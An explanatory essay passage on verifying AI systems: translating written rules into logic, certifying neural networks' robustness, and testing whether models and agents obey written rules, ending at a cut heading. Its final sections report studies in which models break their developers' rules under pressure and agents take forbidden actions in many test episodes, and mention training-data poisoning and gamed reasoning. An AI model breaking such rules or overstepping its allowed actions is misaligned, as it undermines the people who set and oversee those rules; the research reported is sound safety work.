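which contains the same three terms and looks like a reasonable reading of "unless". It orders D for every patient over 65 with normal kidneys. The two formulas give these verdicts for patients over 65:

| Kidney function | Decision | Intended formula | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Give D | Allowed | Allowed |
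| Normal | Withhold D | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Not normal | Give D | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Not normal | Withhold D | Allowed | Allowed |

The mistranslation in the third row is the dangerous one because it loses the prohibition altogether. A solver reasoning correctly from it would find no rule against giving D to a 70-year-old with failing kidneys. The wrong formula is grammatical and consistent, so it produces no error message for a repair step like Logic-LM's to act on.

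Now take a 70-year-old whose kidneys nobody has tested. Under the intended formula, the solver can't conclude that D is forbidden, because her kidneys may be normal. It can't conclude that D is allowed either, because they may not be. The correct result is that the rule and the facts don't settle the matter. Most doctors would presumably order a test first, and a hospital that wants this in the rule has to add it:

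(Over65 and not TestedNormal) → not GiveD

Many databases avoid unsettled cases by treating anything they have no record of as false. For this patient, "kidneys normal" would then be false, and the system would withhold D. But if the programmer had named the variable "kidneys impaired", that would also be false, and the system would allow D. Whether an untested patient gets the drug would therefore depend on how the programmer named the variable.

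The terms also need definitions. Someone has to decide whether a patient aged 65 and a half is "over 65", and which test results count as normal. Clinical guidelines in use contain many such terms. In an explainer on Amazon's checks, HKU SPACE (2025) accepts that the method needs precise rules and does not suit subjective decisions that call for human judgment.

### How often translations go wrong

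Amazon released Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025, promising "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). It was still advertising up to 99% in June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*).

The "up to 99%" figure is the seller's own and describes a best case. A hospital most needs to know how many wrong answers the checker accepts, which this figure doesn't measure. A checker that accepted every answer would detect 100% of the correct ones. If a chatbot gave 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, a checker that accepted 99% of the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones would mark 100 wrong answers as valid, and the 99% figure would still be accurate.

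Amazon's chief executive, Matt Garman, launched Greenlight in December 2026 to apply translated rules to the actions of AI agents. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes his claim that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". Logic can prove that an agent never breaks a formula, but not that the formula means what the company meant, and in Greenlight a language model drafts the formulas from company documents. Amazon evidently knows this, because customers can preview which recorded actions a new rule would have blocked before they accept it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). That is a sensible way to look for misinterpretations.

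Researchers who measure translation directly get much lower figures than 99%. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect several results:

- An AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its translations as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.
- Leading models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for grammar and about 46% for matching what the code does.
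- Models wrote specifications for programs in Verus. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones, and language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

One of the distributed systems was Etcd, which uses a well-known method called Raft to keep copies of data consistent. Claude's description passed every automatic check, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. A model translating a bank's lending policy could make the same mistake by filling in what such policies usually contain.

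A mathematical example from the same article shows how translation can hide a mistake. Researchers gave several models a deliberately false step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One model translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. All the specially trained translators in the study made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating true statements made them most often.

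Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that customers still need experts. But the measurements come from other researchers, and they all support the same conclusion. They cover mathematics and software, which are harder to express in logic than a leave policy, so they don't refute Amazon's figure. But they show that a translation can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, which is a good reason for an independent test of Amazon's checks on wrong answers.

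The best results on short requirements look far better, but they come from cleaned-up tests. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates sentences into temporal logic, which can express rules about order and time, such as "after an alarm, the pump stays off until a nurse resets it". It scored 96.4% and 100% on two strict sets of sentences. Before testing, its developers removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. This made the test fairer, since an ambiguous sentence has no single correct formula, but regulators can't discard the ambiguous parts of a law. When the developers tried translating driving law, the main obstacle was that it used concepts for which the formulas had no terms.

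Translation has worked well on one kind of official document, the long, technical prose standards that define how computers exchange data. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translated such standards into a specialised formal language and used automatically generated tests to correct their drafts. A verified tool then turned the results into code for reading 20 standard network formats. These standards specify the exact layout of data, so a wrong translation quickly fails on a concrete message, but few hospital or lending rules are so easy to test.

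### Rules that nobody wrote down

Unlike the rules in a policy document, many of the rules people expect software to follow aren't written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Such a bug may not cause a crash, so a tester has to know the rule to notice the bug.

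In the experiment on 21 known bugs, Claude did far better when researchers told it the broken rule. The experiment also compared four ways of looking for such bugs. According to Help Net Security, the bugs came from software such as the SQLite database and a library for reading PNG images. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code but not the later fix. It succeeded if it found an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently, and it had three attempts at each bug.

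| Method | Bugs found when given the rule | Bugs found when inferring the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 20 | 11 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 1 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 2 | 0 |

When a model writes an informal correctness proof in ordinary language, a gap in the proof points to a possible bug. In one trial, the model spotted 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but symbolic execution, which uses a solver to explore the paths a program can take, confirmed only two. Given the rule, arguing in words worked far better than the more formal method, and running two versions of the program showed whether the argument was right.

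The difference between 21 and 8 probably overstates the value of written rules, because researchers gave the model the exact rule that the bug broke, which also showed it where to look. A company that wrote down all its rules would give the model hundreds, nearly all of which its code already satisfies. A fairer test would include the broken rule among many others.

Models are also getting better at inferring rules. In code reviews where no rule was supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains some of these results, but there were nine bugs that no model could recall when researchers asked about them without showing the code. Of those nine, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so even the best model missed four.

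An inferred rule is more useful if the model writes it down where people and tools can test it. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system in which a model adds the rules it infers to the program as executable checks. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the checks fail. Such an input shows that either the code or the inferred rule is wrong, and someone has to decide which. On two sets of known bugs, the system found 34% to 370% more than the leading AI systems it was compared with.

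### Testing a specification

Shuvendu Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. His simplest example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one 2, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove both, giving 1, 3, 4. Both readings are reasonable, and only the user knows which is right. Lahiri considers this the central difficulty. Engineers can test code against a specification, but they can check the specification itself only against what the user has in mind.

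People can still learn a lot about a specification by testing it on examples. Lahiri proposes measuring whether a specification accepts correct behaviour (soundness) and rejects incorrect behaviour (completeness). To estimate both, a tester collects cases with known correct outcomes and checks whether the specification accepts them, then changes each outcome and counts how many of the altered cases the specification rejects.

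The mistranslated drug rule fails on both counts. It wrongly rejects withholding D from a patient with normal kidneys, and it wrongly accepts giving D to a patient with failing kidneys. Two well-chosen examples would expose it. The intended formula accepts both giving and withholding D when the kidneys are normal, so a good specification need not reject every altered case. Lahiri therefore reports completeness as a fraction.

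Such tests can catch mistakes that experts miss. Reviewers had labelled one AI-written specification "strong", but automated testing found a flaw in it. The specification was for a program that finds the items two lists have in common, and it required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result meets those requirements, so a program that always returned nothing could have been proved to satisfy the specification.

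A busy pharmacist won't write thousands of examples, but software can generate them. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different outputs. The user sees one of these cases and says whether the output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method suits written rules well. A solver can compare two translations of the drug rule and produce a hypothetical patient for whom they give different answers. The hospital can then ask its pharmacist a question that takes no knowledge of logic to answer, such as "She is 70 and her kidneys are failing. May she have D?"

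NeuroSTAR uses disagreement in a similar way. Several models translate the same sentence, and the system compares their formulas by meaning rather than form until the models converge on one. This should catch an error that only one model makes. But if a misleading sentence leads every model to the same wrong translation, the formulas will match and nobody will be asked about the sentence.

People can also check a translation by reading a description of what it permits, if the description is accurate. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain access rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The paper's tool calculates exactly which requests a rule allows, has a language model simplify the result, and rejects the simplified version if it differs too much from the original. On the hardest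 part of a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93%. Most of that gain evidently came from how the rule was presented, since reviewers judged the same kinds of change with and without the tool.

Once a company has good examples, software can use them to repair the translation. In June 2026 Amazon added a procedure that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). *SCOPE* (2026) similarly turns written policies into programs and sends misjudged cases back to a language model, with instructions not to break the cases already judged correctly. Unlike a solver's error messages, such repairs can fix the drug rule, but they correct only the errors that the examples reveal. If no test includes a patient with failing kidneys, the mistranslation can survive, so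 an auditor should ask to see the tests as well as the formulas.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

A public body could test translation on several hundred rules in force at hospitals, banks and benefit offices. Experts in each field would independently decide a range of cases under each rule. Some cases should leave out a fact, like the missing kidney test. AI systems would then translate the rules into logic without seeing the cases, and a solver would use the translations to decide each case.

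Testers should count three kinds of error separately: wrong answers that the system accepts, right answers that it rejects, and unsettled cases that it treats as settled. To support a claim that the system accepts fewer than 0.1% of wrong answers, they would need to test it on about 3,000 varied wrong answers and find that it accepts none. The cases would have to stay secret until the test was over, so that developers could not tune their products to them.

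The same language models should also decide every case without formulas. If they are just as accurate alone, the solver's only benefit is a record that an auditor can inspect, and a company might reasonably decide that the record isn't worth the trouble. If the solver is clearly more accurate, there is a strong case for requiring it wherever rules are precise.

The experts' answers also help show why the systems fail. If the systems fail mainly on rules that the experts interpret differently, better translation won't help much, and whoever wrote those rules should rewrite them. If they fail on rules that every expert interprets the same way, the translation is at fault, and regulators shouldn't accept a "valid" result until a person has checked the formula.

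## Whether a neural network can itself be certified

Someone has to translate a hospital's written rule into logic before a solver can apply it. A trained neural network needs no translation because its weights already define an exact formula, so tools can prove properties of the network itself as well as of the software around it. The difficulty is finding a property that is worth proving and precise enough to prove.

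Researchers have mostly worked on local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input, for a distance ε, if it predicts the same class for every input within ε of that one. Distance usually means the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image, ε = 2/255 allows every colour value to change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A radiologist would not notice such a change, but an attacker who chooses it carefully can often change an ordinary network's answer.

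A robust network can still be wrong. One that labels every X-ray "healthy" is robust at any distance.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = h1 + h2 − 1

The network predicts class A if the margin is positive. At x = (1, 0), both ReLUs output 1, so the margin is 1 and the prediction is A.

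If each input can vary by up to 0.1, then x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.8. Each ReLU therefore outputs at least 0.8, and the margin is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. This bound is positive, so a few additions certify the prediction for every input in the range without running the network on any of them.

The true minimum is 0.8. As long as neither sum is negative, h1 + h2 equals 2 × x1, which is smallest at x1 = 0.9. The interval method gives a bound that is too low because it allows h1 and h2 to equal 0.8 at the same time. They can't, since h1 reaches 0.8 only when x2 is −0.1 and h2 reaches it only when x2 is +0.1.

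At ε = 0.3, the interval bound on each ReLU falls to 0.4 and the bound on the margin falls to −0.2, so there is no certificate. But the true minimum margin is 0.4, so the network is robust. A failed certificate is therefore not evidence of a fault. A regulator who wants such evidence should ask for a counterexample, an input within the range that changes the prediction. Tools for large networks usually have the same limitation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls them sound but incomplete, meaning that every property they prove is true, but they fail to prove some true properties.

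One remedy is to use zonotopes, which track how each value depends on the inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving limited amounts along fixed directions. In the example, x1 becomes 1 + 0.3a and x2 becomes 0.3b, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. Then h1 is 1 + 0.3a + 0.3b and h2 is 1 + 0.3a − 0.3b. The b terms cancel when the tool adds h1 and h2, so it gets the exact minimum of 0.4. It has to approximate only when a ReLU's input might be positive or negative, because the output then no longer follows a single straight line.

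Another remedy is to split the range of x2. If x2 is between −0.3 and 0, then x1 + x2 is at least 0.4 and x1 − x2 is at least 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.1. If x2 is between 0 and 0.3, the same holds with the two ReLUs swapped. Plain intervals are now enough to prove the property, which they could not do over the whole range. Repeating this wherever a bound is too loose is called branch and bound.

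### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

An exact method gives the right answer for every network if it has enough time. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once a tool fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and standard algorithms handle it well. But a network with 300 ReLUs has about 10^90 combinations of states.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of those combinations. Its algorithm starts from values that break some of the network's equations and repairs them one at a time. It tries the two states of a ReLU separately only when repairs keep failing. Reluplex handled networks with 300 hidden units, up from 10 to 20 with earlier exact tools.

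Its test case was a set of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The networks take up less than 3 MB, whereas the lookup table they were meant to replace takes up over 2 GB.

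Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours of computing, and the tool ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A further property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable and so the specification was wrong.

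These proofs cover only the advisories. Katz and colleagues note that someone would still have to show that an aircraft following the advisories stays clear of others, which requires a model of how aircraft move.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on thousands of other famously hard problems. Their argument builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then

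1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the logical "or". By combining such pieces, one can turn any puzzle of a standard hard type into a network that has a violating input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Few computer scientists expect anyone to find a method that is fast on all of these. But the result concerns the worst case, and engineers can choose networks that are easier to verify.

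### What the tools could prove in 2026

The leading tool today, α,β-CROWN, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines, adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound, and splits on individual ReLUs when the bound is still too loose. It runs on graphics processors, which can bound many of the resulting pieces at once.

α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It and two other tools settled all 186 problems about the collision-avoidance networks within a limit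 of about two minutes per problem, including one on which Reluplex had run out of time.

The overall rate hides large differences, as α,β-CROWN's results on six of the sets show:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings never break physical limits by more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
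| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers are the design behind language models. They multiply numbers that both depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. These ones were already simplified for the purpose, with few layers and one component swapped for an easier one, and they classify only about 60% of their images correctly. (The benchmark's designers had also removed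 the easiest cases, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.)

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result deserves caution. The designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "proved" would rarely be caught there. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that ordinary networks label with well over 90% accuracy. With ε = 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the network would give the correct label under every allowed change. With ε = 8/255, the figures for a similar network were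 57.2% and 35.5%. A hospital would not accept that many extra mistakes on ordinary scans for protection against an attacker who may never appear.

The competition also shows how much these results depend on trusting the tool. When a tool refutes a property, it supplies an input that anyone can run through the network, but when it reports a proof, it usually supplies nothing that others can check. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck finished second with no such answers, although Claude wrote it in two months under the direction of two researchers. That is a good test record, but it doesn't prove that Vibecheck is correct.

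Rounding creates a further gap, because many tools reason about exact arithmetic while processors round. A margin very close to zero can therefore change sign when the network runs on a chip. Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that rounding had left Reluplex's answers correct, and in 2026 the organisers were still revising their rules for borderline cases. They hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every positive answer. The answer could then be checked without trusting the search that produced it, as Lean's kernel does for mathematical proofs.

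### Certificates from random noise

The methods described so far have to analyse every layer of the network. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for much larger models. The user makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the network on them and takes the most common answer.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the top class wins with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The most common answer is then the same for every input within a distance

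R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this result in 2019. They showed that the worst possible network separates the classes with a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. An input moved that far would sit on the boundary, where the vote is tied.

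The distance in this formula is the straight-line distance over all the numbers together, so the radius limits their combined change. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 lets one value go from its minimum to its maximum (a distance of 1), but not two (a distance of 1.41). If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, each can move by less than one step out of 255.

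Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the user computes a lower confidence bound from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, because 0.99 to the power of 688 is about 0.001. The guarantee covers every input within the radius, but there is up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sample overstates p and the stated radius is too large. A hospital that certified 10,000 scans this way should expect up to ten certificates based on a wrong bound. Adding samples increases the radius slowly, and even 100,000 unanimous copies would only raise it from 1.16 to about 1.9.

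The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on the original scan. The hospital therefore has to run the network hundreds of times for each patient, and the noise needed for a useful radius may also hide a small tumour.

### What anyone has certified about language models

Text changes by whole words rather than by small numerical amounts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a tool that can only query the model cannot realistically cover every text up to a given length, and that proofs need a structured set of texts, such as all sentences that fit a grammar.

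Language models turn words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a model can be certified within some distance of those. The same paper objects that this distance has little bearing on what a model should do with strings of words. The limits on how much each layer can magnify a change also multiply. If each of 30 layers can double a change, the whole network can magnify it about a billion times. Limits tight enough for a useful certificate would stop the model from switching its attention sharply from one word to another, which it needs to do.

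A deeper problem is that the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, and the model's advice ought to change. A certificate that the advice never changes when someone adds a word would prove that the model has a dangerous fault. An attacker can also replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, and a certificate limited to small distances would not cover the new wording. The problem is smaller for images, since moving every colour value by one step never turns a healthy lung into a diseased one.

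The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, is an attempt to get closer to meaning. Its designers took medical queries and users' questions about whether they were talking to a human, and made variants of each by altering letters, words or the whole sentence. A language model turned every variant into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing all the variants of each original sentence. The tools had to determine whether a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, puts every point in that box in the right class.

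α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases. The property held in 418 and failed in 662. Some of the failures may be harmless, because the offending point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs have the opposite weakness, since a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The language model that produces the numbers is also outside the proof. The designers suggest using such small networks to screen what reaches a larger system, which is a sensible use for something this size.

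Other recent work accepts less certainty so that it can cover larger models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that a model's performance survives most random variations of an example, up to a stated failure ratio. Among other tools, it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that if the model's margin averages four standard deviations above zero, it drops to zero or below in at most 1 in 16 variations. Unmodified models could be certified only to a limited extent, but many more examples qualified after the researchers corrected a bias that the variations cause. These certificates are useful evidence about typing errors, but they don't protect against someone who deliberately searches for a variation that fails.

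*CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to language models, and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims for bounds that cover several turns of a conversation. But the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification still suits single components, such as the part that processes images. Current guarantees still largely don't cover word-by-word text generation or instruction following.

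Certification can also cover changes to a model's training data, such as false documents an attacker plants on the web. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) starts from an existing method that splits the data into parts, trains a model on each, and takes the answer with the most votes. One altered document affects only one part, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and shrinks the lead by two. So k alterations cannot change the answer if the lead is at least 2k + 1. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, the lead is 40, and altering any 19 documents could not change the answer.

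This works well for a single choice between labels. In generated text, each word affects all the later ones. Most changes of wording do no harm, but changing a dose from 2.2 g to 2.3 g may matter a lot. A useful certificate would therefore have to specify which changes count as harmful, and writing that specification is again the difficult part. Training 100 models instead of one would also heavily burden the developer of a large model, since each would learn from only a hundredth of the data.

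### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

All these methods treat a network as just a set of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm the network carries out, and a correct explanation should make a proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on very small, one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

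Suppose the model reads ten numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 10^18 possible inputs, far too many to run. But an explanation of how the model works might be that it attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program could then check, for each of the 2,016 pairs of a larger and a smaller number, how much attention the smaller one can draw away from the larger. From those results it could calculate a share of inputs on which the model must be right, which is a proven lower limit on the model's accuracy.

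*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which a verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Better explanations give tighter bounds and quicker proofs. An auditor does not have to trust the explanation, because if the verifier is sound, a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound, not a false one. A developer therefore could not game the bound the way it could game a probe.

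The obstacle is what the 2024 paper calls "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight, and a proof has to assume that the resulting errors all push in the wrong direction. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1 in the worst case, but would typically total around 0.1 if their signs were random. Over many layers, the worst-case error soon outweighs everything gained from the explanation. The paper suggests replacing worst-case limits with estimates of typical behaviour, which might work for larger models but would no longer be proof.

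*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies certification to a larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It takes a finding about where the model's attention falls on one input and certifies that the finding holds for all nearby inputs. The main tests covered five text samples and one layer at a time. This is progress in scale, but a guarantee about attention in one layer is much weaker than a guarantee about what the model will tell a user.

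### Claims that certificates can support

A developer with the right certificates could make claims like these:

- No change of up to 2 steps in any colour value would alter the correct label on 66% of a stated set of test images.
- The controller never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is within stated distances and angles ahead.
- No one who altered 19 or fewer training documents could have changed this particular answer.

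Each claim specifies the inputs, the allowed changes and the output, so another team could check it. No existing method can certify that "the model diagnoses safely" or "the model has no hidden aims", and neither statement specifies any of these things.

The first claim is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because the next patient's scan is not in the test set. A hospital could address this by running the certifier on each scan as it arrives and sending the uncertified ones to a radiologist. If its network performed like the one in the example, up to about a third of the scans would go to the radiologist. The network could still be wrong about a scan on which it is certified as stable.

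A guarantee for all inputs at once, called global robustness, would be better. Katz and colleagues tried to prove it by running two copies of a network side by side and limiting how far their outputs could differ, but succeeded only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes* aims to make such proofs more practical. For small controllers, proofs over the whole range of operating conditions are already feasible. In one of the competition's sets, twelve control networks with two to six inputs had to satisfy safety conditions throughout that range, and α,β-CROWN proved that six did and six did not. A regulator could reasonably require such a proof for a controller of that size today.

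For perception, the most valuable extension would be to certify networks against changes that occur in practice, such as glare on a vehicle's camera, instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. One set of problems in the competition uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier must determine whether the classifier labels all of them correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 cases, proving the classifier correct in 64. The guarantee depends on the generator, which becomes part of the trusted base, so someone would have to show that it produces the distortions that occur in real camera images. Any robustness standard would have to specify the kinds of change covered, the generator and ε before two companies' certificates could be compared.

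For language models, the most promising route is to restrict both the input texts and the property to be proved. For example, a pharmacy might want proof that its model never approves more than 10 mg of a drug for any request that fits a standard form. No one has produced such a proof for a large model. A dose limiter outside the model, like the drug pump's, would give the same protection and be far easier to verify. Certifying the network itself is worthwhile mainly where no outside program can do the job, as in reading an X-ray.

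## Whether written rules can be enforced on an AI agent

A dose limiter enforces a single number, but a company that lets an AI agent use its email, files and bank account has pages of rules for it to follow. The model's developer can train the model on a written document so that it tends to obey, or the company can put a program between the agent and its tools to check each action before it runs. Training can cover any rule that people can put into words, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey. The program can guarantee this only for rules that depend on facts it can look up.

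### Training a model on a written document

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, which set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes both background values and explicit rules, which the company uses for training, evaluation and governance. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* objects that models need laws just as people do, especially if they become smarter. The Model Spec and the constitution both contain firm rules and general guidance, so they differ mainly in how a model should handle unclear cases.

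OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method for teaching a model such a document, in December 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant rules, and the model reasons about the rules in writing before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. The developer trains the model on those examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it has to recall them.
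4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for answers that the second model judges compliant. The judge doesn't see the written reasoning at this stage, which gives the model less incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good.

Each step relies on a language model's reading of ordinary language, and none of them produces a certificate. Only tests can show whether the training worked.

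### How often models break their developers' rules

*SpecEval* (2025) had models judge whether answers complied with individual statements in a developer's own document. When each company's model judged itself, Anthropic scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar scores.

A more demanding study, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, used an AI auditor to invent situations that might lead a model to break its rules. A second search looked for simpler failures the auditor had missed, and the researchers then checked the suspicious conversations against those rules. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Violations of the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Better training on the documents may not explain all of the improvement,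 because the newer models also differ in many other ways.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, report much higher rates. They had a model extract individual rules from the documents and wrote four tests for each, ranging from a direct request to one that pressures the model to break the rule. GPT-4o failed 58 of 160 tests of the Model Spec's firm rules, which use words like "must". On the firm rules in Anthropic's constitution, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 tests and a Claude Sonnet model failed 3 of 87. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, they also ran the newer GPT-5.5 on half the tests. It failed 31.7% of those on the Model Spec's firm rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22–23% for the two Claude models, whose developer did not write the Model Spec.

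Part of the difference from the other study comes from the method. Rhodes and Singer found that extraction tends to drop a rule's qualifications. "Do not share the file unless the owner agrees" might become "do not share the file", and a model that correctly applied the exception would then be marked as failing. They also left out 88 rules about prohibited content, which models follow more reliably than most other rules. Both the dropped qualifications and the omitted rules raise the measured failure rate.

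The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer rescored a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's failure rate on firm rules was 35.0% with a judge from Anthropic, 22.5% with one from Google and 42.5% with one from OpenAI. The ranking of the models hardly changed. A regulator could therefore use such tests to compare models, but under a legal limit such as "breaks fewer than 30% of firm rules", the same answers could pass or fail depending on the judge. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced OpenAI's own suite of tests in March, so a regulator publishing a limit would have to specify which suite and judge to use.

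A developer can't train a model on the internal rules of every company that will use it, so companies usually put their rules in the model's instructions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke forbidden actions. The model took such actions in over 98% of episodes when it hadn't seen the policy and in 13–15% when the policy was in its instructions. Results on business tasks look better. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran each of 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions 16 times, and agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of trials. Agents failed mostly by leaving jobs incomplete.

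### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

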